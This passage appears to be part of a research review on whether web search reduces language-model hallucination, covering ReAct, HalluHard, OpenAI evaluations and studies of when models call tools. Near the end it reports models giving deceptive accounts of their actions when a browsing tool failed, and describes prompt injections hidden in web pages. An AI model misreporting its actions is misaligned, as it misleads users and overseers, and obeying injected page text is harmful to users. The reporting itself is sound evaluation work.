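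The rows for wording show how strict exact match is. One chain-of-thought answer was "Psych", the name of a television series, but the stored answer was a sentence describing the series. Counting such answers as right would raise both methods' scores to about 49%.

### How reliable the estimate is

Each group had only 50 trajectories, but the difference in hallucinated failures is too large for chance to explain. ReAct had none in its 50, so its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, while chain of thought's could be as low as about 42%. Even at these rates, the estimate would be about 6 hallucinated trajectories per 100 questions for ReAct and 34 for chain of thought. The difference among right answers is much weaker evidence because it comes from only three trajectories for ReAct and seven for chain of thought.

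The published percentages are also inconsistent with a group of exactly 50 trajectories. Each trajectory would count for two percentage points, so every percentage should be even, but ReAct's failure rates are 47%, 23% and 29%. Either the group was a different size or the figures contain an error, though neither is likely to change the overall conclusion.

The labels are a bigger concern. Yao and colleagues assigned them to their own method's output, and they could tell the methods apart because only ReAct trajectories contain searches. The categories also leave room for judgment. In one chain-of-thought trajectory, the model gave founding dates of 1873 for Vanderbilt University and 1836 for Emory University, wrote that Vanderbilt came first, and then answered "Emory". Only the comparison is wrong. Yao and colleagues list this under hallucinated reasoning or facts, the only category for a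 right answer with a faulty trace. When the model similarly misjudged which of two basketball players was older and answered wrongly, they called it a reasoning error.

Only ReAct's errors can be classed as failed searches, which makes its hallucination rate look better. Without a tool, a model that lacks a fact must guess or decline, and a wrong guess may count as a hallucination. If a model with a tool searches, finds nothing and then guesses wrong, the error could count as a failed search instead. In one example, ReAct was asked whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first. It found a page about a district of Venice and no page for *About Time*, then wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film and guessed "San Marco", which was right. If every failed search had also involved an invented fact, ReAct's total hallucinations would rise from 2 to about 18 per 100 questions,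 still less than half of chain of thought's 44.

The weak search tool puts ReAct at a disadvantage. It requires a nearly exact page name and returns only a few sentences, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that much better retrieval systems existed. They chose it to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model reason about what to look for. A better tool would probably have prevented some of the 17 failed searches, so the HotpotQA result provides little evidence of how much a good search engine can improve accuracy.

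### Switching between memory and search

Since the methods failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them. For the part that relied on memory, they used self-consistency, in which the model writes 21 separate chains of thought and the most common answer wins. They tested two rules for switching:

- Start with ReAct, and use self-consistency if ReAct gives no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER.
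- Start with self-consistency, and use ReAct if fewer than half of the chains agree on an answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency alone | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best specially trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

Starting with ReAct worked best on HotpotQA, and starting with self-consistency worked best on FEVER. The better order scored 1.7 points higher than self-consistency alone on HotpotQA and 4.2 points higher on FEVER. Most of the improvement over plain ReAct on HotpotQA therefore came from having the model answer from memory many times. Both combinations scored far below systems trained specifically for these tasks, on about 140,000 examples for HotpotQA and 90,000 for FEVER.

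On HotpotQA, using self-consistency only when ReAct gave no answer raised the score from 27.4 to 35.1. This 7.7-point gain means that ReAct left at least 7.7% of the questions unanswered. If self-consistency was as accurate on those questions as on the whole set (33.4%), the share was about 23% (7.7/0.334).

On that assumption, ReAct gave no answer to about 23 of every 100 questions and a false answer to about 28, which together make up its 51 real failures. Chain of thought has no step limit, so most of its 51 failures were probably false answers. ReAct may therefore have nearly halved the number of false answers on HotpotQA, though it gave no more right ones. The estimate is uncertain because the questions on which ReAct got stuck may also have been unusually hard to answer from memory, in which case it left more than 23% unanswered.

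### Training smaller models on ReAct trajectories

Yao and colleagues also trained two smaller PaLM models, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, to use each of the four methods. They trained the models for ReAct on 3,000 trajectories in which it had led to a correct answer, and built the data for the other methods the same way. Before this training, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on both models, which had difficulty learning to combine reasoning and acting from a few examples. ReAct became the best method after training. With it, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

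The ReAct paper argues that training on answers or chains of thought teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them invented, while training on searches teaches it how to find facts, a skill that carries over to new questions. This fits the results, but the measure was exact match on HotpotQA, so the experiment doesn't show whether training also reduced hallucination. The filter for training examples checked only the final answers. If 6% of the 3,000 ReAct examples contained hallucinations, the same rate as among correct trajectories in the labeled sample, that would be about 180 examples.

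### The claim about interpretability and trust

Yao and colleagues also claimed that ReAct makes a model easier to understand. They describe its trajectories in the abstract as "more interpretable than baselines without reasoning traces". In the introduction, they write that people can readily distinguish the model's own knowledge from outside information and can "inspect reasoning traces to understand the decision basis of model actions". They call ReAct's trajectories "more grounded, fact-driven, and trustworthy" than chain of thought's in the error analysis. In a Google blog post from November 2022, they list the benefits as "interpretability, diagnosability, and controllability".

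The claim that readers can tell whether a fact came from a search or from the model's memory is fairly well supported, because they can compare each thought with the observations before it. In the *San Marco* example, no search result mentions a 2013 film, so that fact must have come from the model's memory. This check works even if the thoughts don't show why the model gave its answer.

Understanding "the decision basis" of an action is a stronger claim, because it requires the trace to be faithful. The hand labels can't establish this, since they record only whether the facts and reasoning were correct. In the chain-of-thought example about the two universities, the trace contradicts the answer, and a reader relying on it would have expected "Vanderbilt". Yao and colleagues showed that editing two thoughts in a household game changed what the model did next, though later work has questioned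 how much ReAct's success depends on its thoughts. In Yao and colleagues' question-answering tests, adding thoughts to Act raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2 points on FEVER, but thoughts can improve accuracy without accurately explaining the actions that follow them.

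## The same model with search on and off

ReAct paired a 2022 model with a search tool that returned a few sentences at a time. Two later sets of tests ran the same newer models with and without modern web search. In August 2025, OpenAI measured the share of claims in long answers that were false. In February 2026, Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, which measures the share of claims that the cited sources don't support. Search lowered the error rate in 19 of the 23 comparisons, by anywhere from less than half a percentage point to more than 50 percentage points.

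### OpenAI's results on long answers

OpenAI gave five models the biography prompts from FActScore and the prompts from LongFact-Objects (specific things) and LongFact-Concepts (broad concepts). Each model answered with its browsing tool on and with it off, and o3 graded the claims. Each cell shows OpenAI's charted share of claims with errors, first with browsing off and then with it on.

| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
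|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

These values are based on reading the bars in the order of the charts' legends. They are consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3 in both settings on all three sets, since the ratios between the two models range from 5.4 to 6.5.

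On FActScore, browsing lowered o3's error rate by 18.5 points, from about one claim in four to one in eighteen. gpt-5-thinking's rate fell by only 2.7 points because it started much lower. The proportional reductions were similar, at 76% for o3 and 73% for gpt-5-thinking. But browsing would spare readers many more errors with o3, about 185 per 1,000 biographical claims, compared with 27 for gpt-5-thinking.

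On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it. The older GPT-4o, also without browsing, had an error rate of 5.6% on FActScore, about the same as o3 with browsing. Perhaps o3 included more doubtful claims in its biographies. That seems more likely than GPT-4o having more factual knowledge, since GPT-4o answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web and o3 answered 54%. Error rates without search depend on how readily a model makes doubtful claims as well as on its factual knowledge, so search can look very effective when the baseline model makes too many doubtful claims.

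### Why the gain depends on what the model knows

Suppose a model answers incorrectly whenever it lacks a fact, and a search tool corrects 80% of these errors. If the model lacks 5% of the facts it needs, search lowers its error rate from 5% to 1%. If it lacks 30%, search lowers the rate from 30% to 6%, a drop six times as large in percentage points.

LongFact is close to the first case. Fan and colleagues note that its topics are mostly well documented on the web, so models have probably seen the facts many times in training. Biographies contain many dates, places and job titles, which follow no pattern and which models often get wrong. All five models made the most errors on biographies when they answered from memory, and browsing helped each of them most there.

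The example doesn't explain why browsing also removed a smaller proportion of errors on LongFact-Concepts, where o3's rate fell by 24%. Across the three sets, o3's error rates ranged from 5.9% to 24.2% closed-book, but only from 4.5% to 5.7% with browsing on. o4-mini shows a similar pattern. The remaining errors therefore seem to have less to do with missing knowledge. A model can misread a page, oversimplify an explanation or add a detail it didn't look up, and the grader can mark a true claim false. If such errors made up most of o3's 5.9% closed-book rate on LongFact-Concepts, browsing would have corrected few of them.

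Grading mistakes matter most when error rates are lowest. If the grader wrongly rejected one true claim in 200, that would account for about half of gpt-5-thinking's 1.0% error rate on FActScore with browsing. The true rate could be lower, and a comparison near 1% can't show much further improvement.

The charts also give error rates without the number of claims behind them. If browsing led o3 to write 31% more claims about broad concepts, its answers would contain as many false claims as before, even at the lower rate. On FActScore's biographies, it would have to write more than four times as many claims to cancel the gain, so that result is much more secure. A model that reads web pages may also make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. This could explain why o4-mini's error rate on concepts rose from 2.3% to 3.1%, though the rise could also be chance.

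### HalluHard's questions and conversations

By the time of these tests, the best models had few errors left to correct on LongFact. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be difficult even with search, using detailed questions in fields where errors have serious consequences. It has 950 opening ("seed") questions.

| Domain | Seed questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 250 | 200 from an existing set of legal questions and 50 that a model wrote in the style of past California bar exams |
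| Research questions | 250 | Written by GPT-5-mini from abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000 |
| Medical guidelines | 250 | Written by GPT-5-mini from guidelines published before 2023, such as those of the British health institute NICE |
| Coding | 200 | Requests for help in Python, Scala, R or Elixir |

The tested model answers the seed question. A second model, playing the user, then asks two follow-up questions, writing each one after reading the conversation so far, for a total of three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

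The reported rate is an average over the three turns. In the three domains that require citations, models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that the models build on their earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. A single-question test would miss these repeated errors. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation because requests tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

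To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations from each of the domains with citations and sampled up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model in each domain. The judge is the full-text grader described earlier, which opens the cited pages and PDFs.

Code rarely comes with citations, so a different judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, assesses each coding answer as a whole. An answer counts as a hallucination if it installs a package, imports a component or calls a function that doesn't exist. For example, calling `pandas.read_jsonl` counts because the data library pandas has no function of that name. Each answer counts only once, however many such errors it contains, so the coding figures are shares of answers, while the figures for the other domains are shares of claims.

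### HalluHard with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking, the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers, both with and without search. They left out Gemini's search because the judge couldn't open the links it returned, and they didn't test open-weight models with search because those models' standard interfaces had no built-in search tool. The table shows the two models' hallucination rates with search off, then on.

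| Domain | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

With search on, the average rate halved for Opus 4.5 and fell by 15.6 points for GPT-5.2-thinking. These averages combine shares of claims with shares of coding answers. Excluding coding, the rate fell from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

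As in OpenAI's tests, search helped most where the failure rate without it was highest. On research and medical questions, where both models failed on about three quarters of claims or more without search, turning it on lowered the rates by 23 to 56 points. In the legal and coding tests, the change ranged from a 16-point drop to a 3-point rise. With search, Opus 4.5's failure rates in all four subjects were between 29% and 33%.

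With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate rose by 2.1 points on legal cases and Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 points on coding, but both increases could be chance. The standard error of the difference is at least 1.7 points for the legal result and about 2.6 points for the coding result, and the real uncertainty is greater because claims and answers from the same conversation aren't independent. The results still make it unlikely that search helped either model much in these domains.

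Reasoning effort had a larger effect than search on GPT-5.2's legal answers. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. With search, the rate was 35.6% at medium effort, the setting used in the main comparison. The rise from low to medium effort without search suggests that differences of several points can arise for reasons unrelated to search. Still, on these figures, a user with a legal question would have done better with high effort and no search than with medium effort and search.

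One reason may be the kind of question. In one of the legal examples, the question is whether the court may admit testimony that a mechanic on trial for assault had said the night before that he planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The question supplies the facts, and the rules of evidence are in many textbooks. The hard part is choosing and applying the right rule, and a search result may not help with that. Opus 4.5 did improve by 12 points on legal cases, so this can't be the whole explanation.

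The coding results are harder to explain. Documentation for software packages is online, so a search can confirm whether a function exists. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate halved, as expected, but Opus 4.5's did not fall. Each model used its own developer's search tool with default settings, so one tool may have been better at finding documentation, or one model may have looked for it more often.

### Real sources that do not support the statement

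For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report separate rates for reference and content failures. With search, the share of claims with a nonexistent or misidentified source fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content-grounding failures, in which the source doesn't support the claim, also fell but remained much more common, going from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

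The two kinds of failure overlap, because a nonexistent source can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Every claim then falls into one of three groups.

| Outcome for each claim | Opus 4.5, off → on | GPT-5.2-thinking, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Source missing or misidentified | 38.6% → 7.0% | 28.1% → 6.4% |
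| Real source, statement unsupported | 45.4% → 22.6% | 47.2% → 46.2% |
| Real source, statement supported | 16.0% → 70.4% | 24.7% → 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, the drop in bad references accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The share of claims with a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. Search may still have affected content, because far more claims had a real source that could be checked. Among claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 74% to 24%.

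Fan and colleagues give a practical reason for the remaining failures. The models couldn't open PDFs from the links their searches returned, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model could find the right paper, see only its title and a short extract, and then describe methods or results it hadn't read. The judge could open the PDF and see that the description was wrong or missing.

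Claude also cited many more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in content failures. An encyclopedia article is usually a web page that the model can read in full, so Opus 4.5's lower rate of these failures is weak evidence that it reads its sources more carefully. If both models had been able to open PDFs, GPT-5.2-thinking might have gained more from search.

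Without search, a model must also recall its sources, so some of the statements that failed may have been true. The drop from 60.0% to 30.2% therefore isn't comparable with the drops in OpenAI's tests, where the grader judged whether the claims were true.

### Results from later in 2026

OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by July 2026, so HalluHard's figures for GPT-5.2 describe an older model. Newer models may make fewer errors with or without search. Without search, the average hallucination rate on HalluHard fell 11 points, from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Search lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's rate by another 15.6 points.

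OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts: ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had over 60% lower rates on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

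These are comparisons between models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from search. The flagged conversations also favor a new model, since OpenAI chose them because older models had failed in them. But Sol improved about as much on the other two sets, so this selection probably isn't the main reason for its lower error rates.

Comparing two models can conceal the effect of search, as with an earlier pair, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. On ChatGPT conversations with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main's share of incorrect claims was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's. Without browsing, on the LongFact and FActScore prompts, gpt-5-main had no clear advantage, with error rates of 0.8%, 1.3% and 6.9% against GPT-4o's 0.9%, 1.1% and 5.6%. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively, and better browsing could account for the improvement on ChatGPT conversations, but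 so could the difference in prompts. Separating the two explanations would require testing both models on the same conversations with browsing off.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests recall from memory and answering with search separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that FACTS uses Brave for web searches and keeps some questions private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The article also notes that Google created the benchmark and that a Google model leads it. Because the two tests use different questions, the gap between a model's scores reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the value of search. FACTS is therefore better suited to comparing how well models use search than to measuring how many errors search prevents.

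### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

A model with search turned on may not use it for every answer, so a "search on" result can average over answers with and without a search. If o3 had searched for 80% of the biographies, for example, its 18.5-point improvement on FActScore would mean an improvement of about 23 points on the ones it searched for.

Search also gives a model more text to work through and often more steps before it answers, and some of the benefit could come from this additional work. A stricter test would compare search with an equal amount of additional reasoning from memory, because higher reasoning effort alone lowered GPT-5.2's legal error rate. More effort didn't help Opus 4.5 in the same way. Its legal error rate without search was 46.2% at low effort, 44.7% at medium and 44.8% at high, while the number of different references in its answers rose from 734 to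 1,073.

HalluHard's fixed sample of claims makes the rates easier to compare, because a model can't lower its rate by writing only one or two safe claims per answer. But the sample doesn't measure how much of the question a model answered, so part of the drop in the rate with search could come from more cautious answers.

The search tool may also fail. In a separate test, OpenAI gave models browsing tasks with a broken tool and measured how often their responses were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. The gain from search in ordinary use therefore depends on how often the tool works and, when it fails, on whether the model's answer discloses the failure.

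Web pages can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in content the model will read. These could lead the model to give a false answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for resisting such attacks in search results and other tool outputs, where higher is better. The score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1-thinking to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't measure factual accuracy, but they suggest that an older model could be less accurate on hostile web pages than its results on ordinary ones indicate.

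### Where search helps most and least

Search improves accuracy most on short questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's accuracy was 55% from memory and 95.1% with web search. Fan and colleagues report 90% for a search version of GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o from memory. The figures with and without search come from separate tests, and the models may have found some of the benchmark's answers online, but neither problem is likely to explain gains of 40 points or more.

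A SimpleQA question usually needs one fact that the model can copy from a page. Biographies need many such facts, and search removed about three quarters or more of the errors in them. HalluHard's research questions also concern details that models rarely know, but the evidence may be deep inside a paper, and the model has to describe it accurately. With search on, models find the paper more reliably than they describe the evidence.

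Search helps least when the model already knows the subject or when the hard part is applying a known rule. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking's error rate on broad concepts was only 1.1%, and browsing lowered it to 0.7%. On the numerical estimates described earlier, search made the models' answers worse overall.

The hardest subjects to judge are those that a model's training text barely covers. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models declined questions about the invented items more often and gave false answers about the real ones more often. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure real title to prompt a guess, but nothing about an invented one. If so, a model that searches only when a subject seems completely unfamiliar would skip many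 of the searches it most needs.

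## Choosing whether to call a tool, and which one

A model with a search tool usually decides when to use it. It can give a wrong answer from memory when a search would have corrected the error, or search when it already had the right answer and replace it with a wrong one. It can also choose an unsuitable tool or request one that doesn't exist.

### When a call pays

A call is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than its cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express this rule as an inequality. In simplified form, a model should call a tool if

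*P*(right after a call) − *P*(right from memory) > (extra cost of the call) / (value of a right answer).

Suppose fees and delay offset 5% of the value of a right answer, so the right-hand side is 0.05. For the title of an obscure dissertation, a model might have a 0.2 chance of being right from memory and a 0.85 chance after a search. The gain is 0.65, so it should search. For the year a famous novel came out, the chances might be 0.9 from memory and 0.8 after a search, because the search sometimes returns the date of a later edition. The gain is −0.1, or 100 more wrong answers per 1,000 such questions, so the model should answer from memory even if searching involves no fees or delay.

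Overuse means calling a tool when the expected gain in accuracy isn't worth the cost, and underuse means not calling one when it is. Overuse adds factual errors only when the call lowers the chance of a right answer. Otherwise, it just wastes money. For example, a search that raises the chance of a right answer from 0.90 to 0.93 isn't worth a cost of 0.05, but it still prevents a few errors.

The rule counts only correct answers, so it gives no credit when a search leads a model to decline a question it would have answered wrongly. It would include that benefit if it also subtracted a penalty for wrong answers, as the scoring rules described earlier do.

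A model can't observe either probability before it chooses, so it has to estimate them. ReAct's switching rules used rough estimates, such as how many of 21 sampled answers agreed.

### Models' choices compared with the best choices

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models answer the same questions three times: without a tool, with a forced tool call, and with the choice left to the model. Comparing the first two answers shows whether a call would have helped, and the third shows whether the model made one. Six were open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

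Three of the six tasks tested arithmetic with a calculator, and the other three used web search. In the first search task, the models described 500 people, places and other things mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. The second had 500 real user queries, and the third had 314 short questions with stored answers. For descriptions and user queries, the score is the average percentage of claims in a response that a grader found correct. A response with no claims scores zero, so declining to answer scores the same as getting every claim wrong. The percentages in brackets show how often the model searched.

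| Task | Model | Never search | Always search | Free choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 (32%) | 94 (39%) |
| Descriptions | GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 76 | 72 (30%) | 81 (61%) |
| Descriptions | Mistral 3.1 24B | 70 | 83 | 70 (0%) | 88 (51%) |
| User queries | GPT-5.5 | 85 | 87 | 87 (32%) | 94 (40%) |
| User queries | GPT-OSS-120B | 53 | 45 | 57 (38%) | 66 (36%) |
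| Short questions | GPT-5.5 | 65 | 57 | 66 (49%) | 76 (11%) |
| Short questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 76 | 76 (100%) | 79 (41%) |

Mistral clearly underused search on descriptions. It never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 13 points. GPT-OSS-120B showed some skill in choosing when to search on user queries, where it scored higher when free to choose than when it always searched or never searched.

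The short questions are marked right or wrong, so the table also shows how many answers a forced search changed. For GPT-5.5, the best choice in hindsight scores 11 points above answering from memory, so search corrected 11 answers in every 100. Always searching scores 19 points below the best choice, so search also replaced 19 answers marked right with answers marked wrong. Some of those 19 new answers may have been right. One question asks for the richest billionaire in China, and a search that finds the current name would be marked wrong if the stored answer is out of date. For GPT-OSS-120B, search corrected 41 answers in every 100 and changed 3 from right to wrong.

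No model could match the best choice in hindsight in practice, because that requires seeing both answers first. Chance also inflates the hindsight score, since GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and taking the better of two runs raises the score even if search makes no difference. GPT-5.5's poor choices therefore lower its score by less than the gap of 7 to 10 points in the table.

Search helped most where the model did poorly from memory. GPT-OSS-120B scored below 90% from memory on 350 of the 500 descriptions, and forcing it to search moved 44% of these into a higher score band. Of the other 150, where it scored 90% or more, 32% dropped to a lower band. Responses in the top band can only stay there or fall, so chance explains some of these drops, but others have a visible cause. For example, when asked what it knew about "Sky Blue", the model described the color from memory and every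 claim was correct. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and an American women's team. The model then wrote about the two clubs, reversed the old and new names of Coventry's stadium, and scored 58%.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, without mentioning a tool. The replies poorly predicted both whether the models needed help and how they behaved. GPT-5.5 sometimes reported needing help when it didn't, and sometimes reported needing none when it did. It also sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

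### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

A model's internal state may contain a better estimate of whether it needs a tool than its replies do. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 18 task types to test this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. A third of the types depend on whether the model knows a fact, and the rest on whether it can reliably do a calculation or follow a procedure, such as tracing a program. Each type has easy, medium and hard versions.

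The six open models tested, from the Qwen3 and Llama families, overused tools by default. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls by an average of 0.46 per task, but it also cut accuracy by 8.4 points because the models skipped necessary calls. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool reduced accuracy even more in the Llama models, from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger one. These two models wrote that they would call a tool but did not produce a valid request, much like the small model that wrote that it needed to search for the director of *The Great Silence*.

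Sun and colleagues then examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The method has three steps:

1. Make the model answer each of 900 training tasks without tools. Label a task "tool needed" if the model fails and "not needed" if it succeeds.
2. Record the hidden states at the last piece of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
3. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the label.

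On 2,250 new tasks, the probe was given random pairs in which only one task needed a tool. It ranked that task higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When both tasks had the same difficulty level, the lowest result was 83%, so the probe wasn't just telling easy tasks from hard ones.

The researchers steered the choice by starting the model's response with a sentence that matched the probe's prediction, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that it needed a tool. The model then wrote the rest. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, about a fifth of the drop caused by telling models that tools were expensive. The sentence only partly steered the Llama models, so the researchers had to force the format of their responses.

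The main benefit of steering is fewer tool calls. The steered models made slightly more errors than the unsteered ones, so most of the calls the probe removed had been unnecessary rather than harmful. The test of factual knowledge also leaves out the most difficult cases, because its hard questions are about invented entities, which no model can know. Fan and colleagues found that models give false answers more often about obscure real works than about invented ones, and a probe that recognizes invented names might still miss the obscure real works.

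The experiment also doesn't fully support the paper's title. The probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it when choosing. This difference matters when judging whether written reasoning explains a choice.

Wu and colleagues tried a similar classifier on their own tasks. When it decided whether to search, Mistral's score on descriptions rose from 70 to 79 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 72 to 76, mostly because it triggered needed searches that the models would have skipped. A second classifier, meant to predict whether a search would help, was much less reliable. Whether a model lacks a fact depends only on the model and the question, but whether a search helps also depends on what it returns.

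### Why models call tools they don't need

Zeng and colleagues gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, mathematics problems and a tool that runs Python code. On problems the models usually solved without the tool, access to it lowered average accuracy from 93.2% to 86.4%. On problems they usually failed without it, access raised average accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%. Yet the models called the tool almost as often on the first group (0.53 times per problem) as on the second (0.58).

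Both changes are probably exaggerated. The researchers sorted the problems by how often each model solved them without the tool, and appear to have used those same runs as the baseline. Some problems would then count as easy because of lucky runs, and accuracy on them would fall in a second test with or without the tool.

The first explanation is that models misjudge which problems they can solve without a tool. To measure this, the researchers collected 1,024 unaided answers to each problem. Qwen3-8B both overused and underused its tool. It made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time unaided, and often made none on problems it got right less than 20% of the time. Training another model, ReTool-32B, to prefer solutions with few calls reduced its calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by 3 points.

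The second explanation is the reward used in training. If developers reward only a correct final answer, calls carry no penalty, and even a tiny gain justifies a call under the rule. During such training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. When the researchers deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call, calls in the final evaluation fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

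If calling a tool carries no penalty, a model may make unnecessary calls, but the rule still excludes calls that would lower accuracy. Harmful calls happen only when the model misjudges how reliable its memory or the tool is. Zeng and colleagues did not test search, and they note that their findings may not carry over to it.

### The cost of the calling procedure

Calling a tool can reduce accuracy even when the tool works, because the model has to follow a format, write valid requests and use the results. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss the "tool-use tax" and measures it with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on two question sets. GSM8K tests reasoning with school arithmetic problems, and the only tool was a calculator. HotpotQA, also used in the ReAct experiment, consists of factual questions, and the tools could search and read sentences,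 compare values and calculate.

The experiment moves from plain reasoning to full tool use in stages, each adding one component:

1. The model reasons step by step without tools.
2. The prompt adopts the format for tool calls, but there are still no tools.
3. The model can make calls, but they return a useless placeholder.
4. The calls return real results.

The change in accuracy between stages 1 and 2 is the loss from the format. The change between stages 2 and 3 is the loss from the calling procedure, and the change between stages 3 and 4 is the gain from execution. These changes add up to the total difference between using tools and reasoning without them. The table gives each in percentage points.

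| Question set | Model | Format | Calling procedure | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

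The totals are more informative than the middle columns. A model that sends a sum to a calculator and gets a placeholder back may fail because it has no result, even if it followed the procedure perfectly. The third stage therefore probably overstates both the performance loss from the procedure and the gain from execution by the same amount.

Execution gained so little overall because the models could already do most of what the tools did. On GSM8K, the same model had solved without tools 90% to 95% of the problems that real results rescued from failure in the third stage. On HotpotQA, the share was 88% for Qwen3-4B but only 56% for GPT-4.1-mini.

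Zhang and colleagues added four kinds of distracting text to the test questions: background on the same topic, paraphrases of the evidence, facts about similar people or things, and hedges such as "reportedly". They conclude that the benefits of tools often don't outweigh the drawbacks when such text is present. In their GSM8K results, however, the loss from using tools is even larger on the original questions.

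| Model | Original: no tools → tools | Facts about similar entities added: no tools → tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0% → 51.2% | 81.4% → 48.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% → 77.6% | 89.4% → 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2% → 75.4% | 89.2% → 76.6% |

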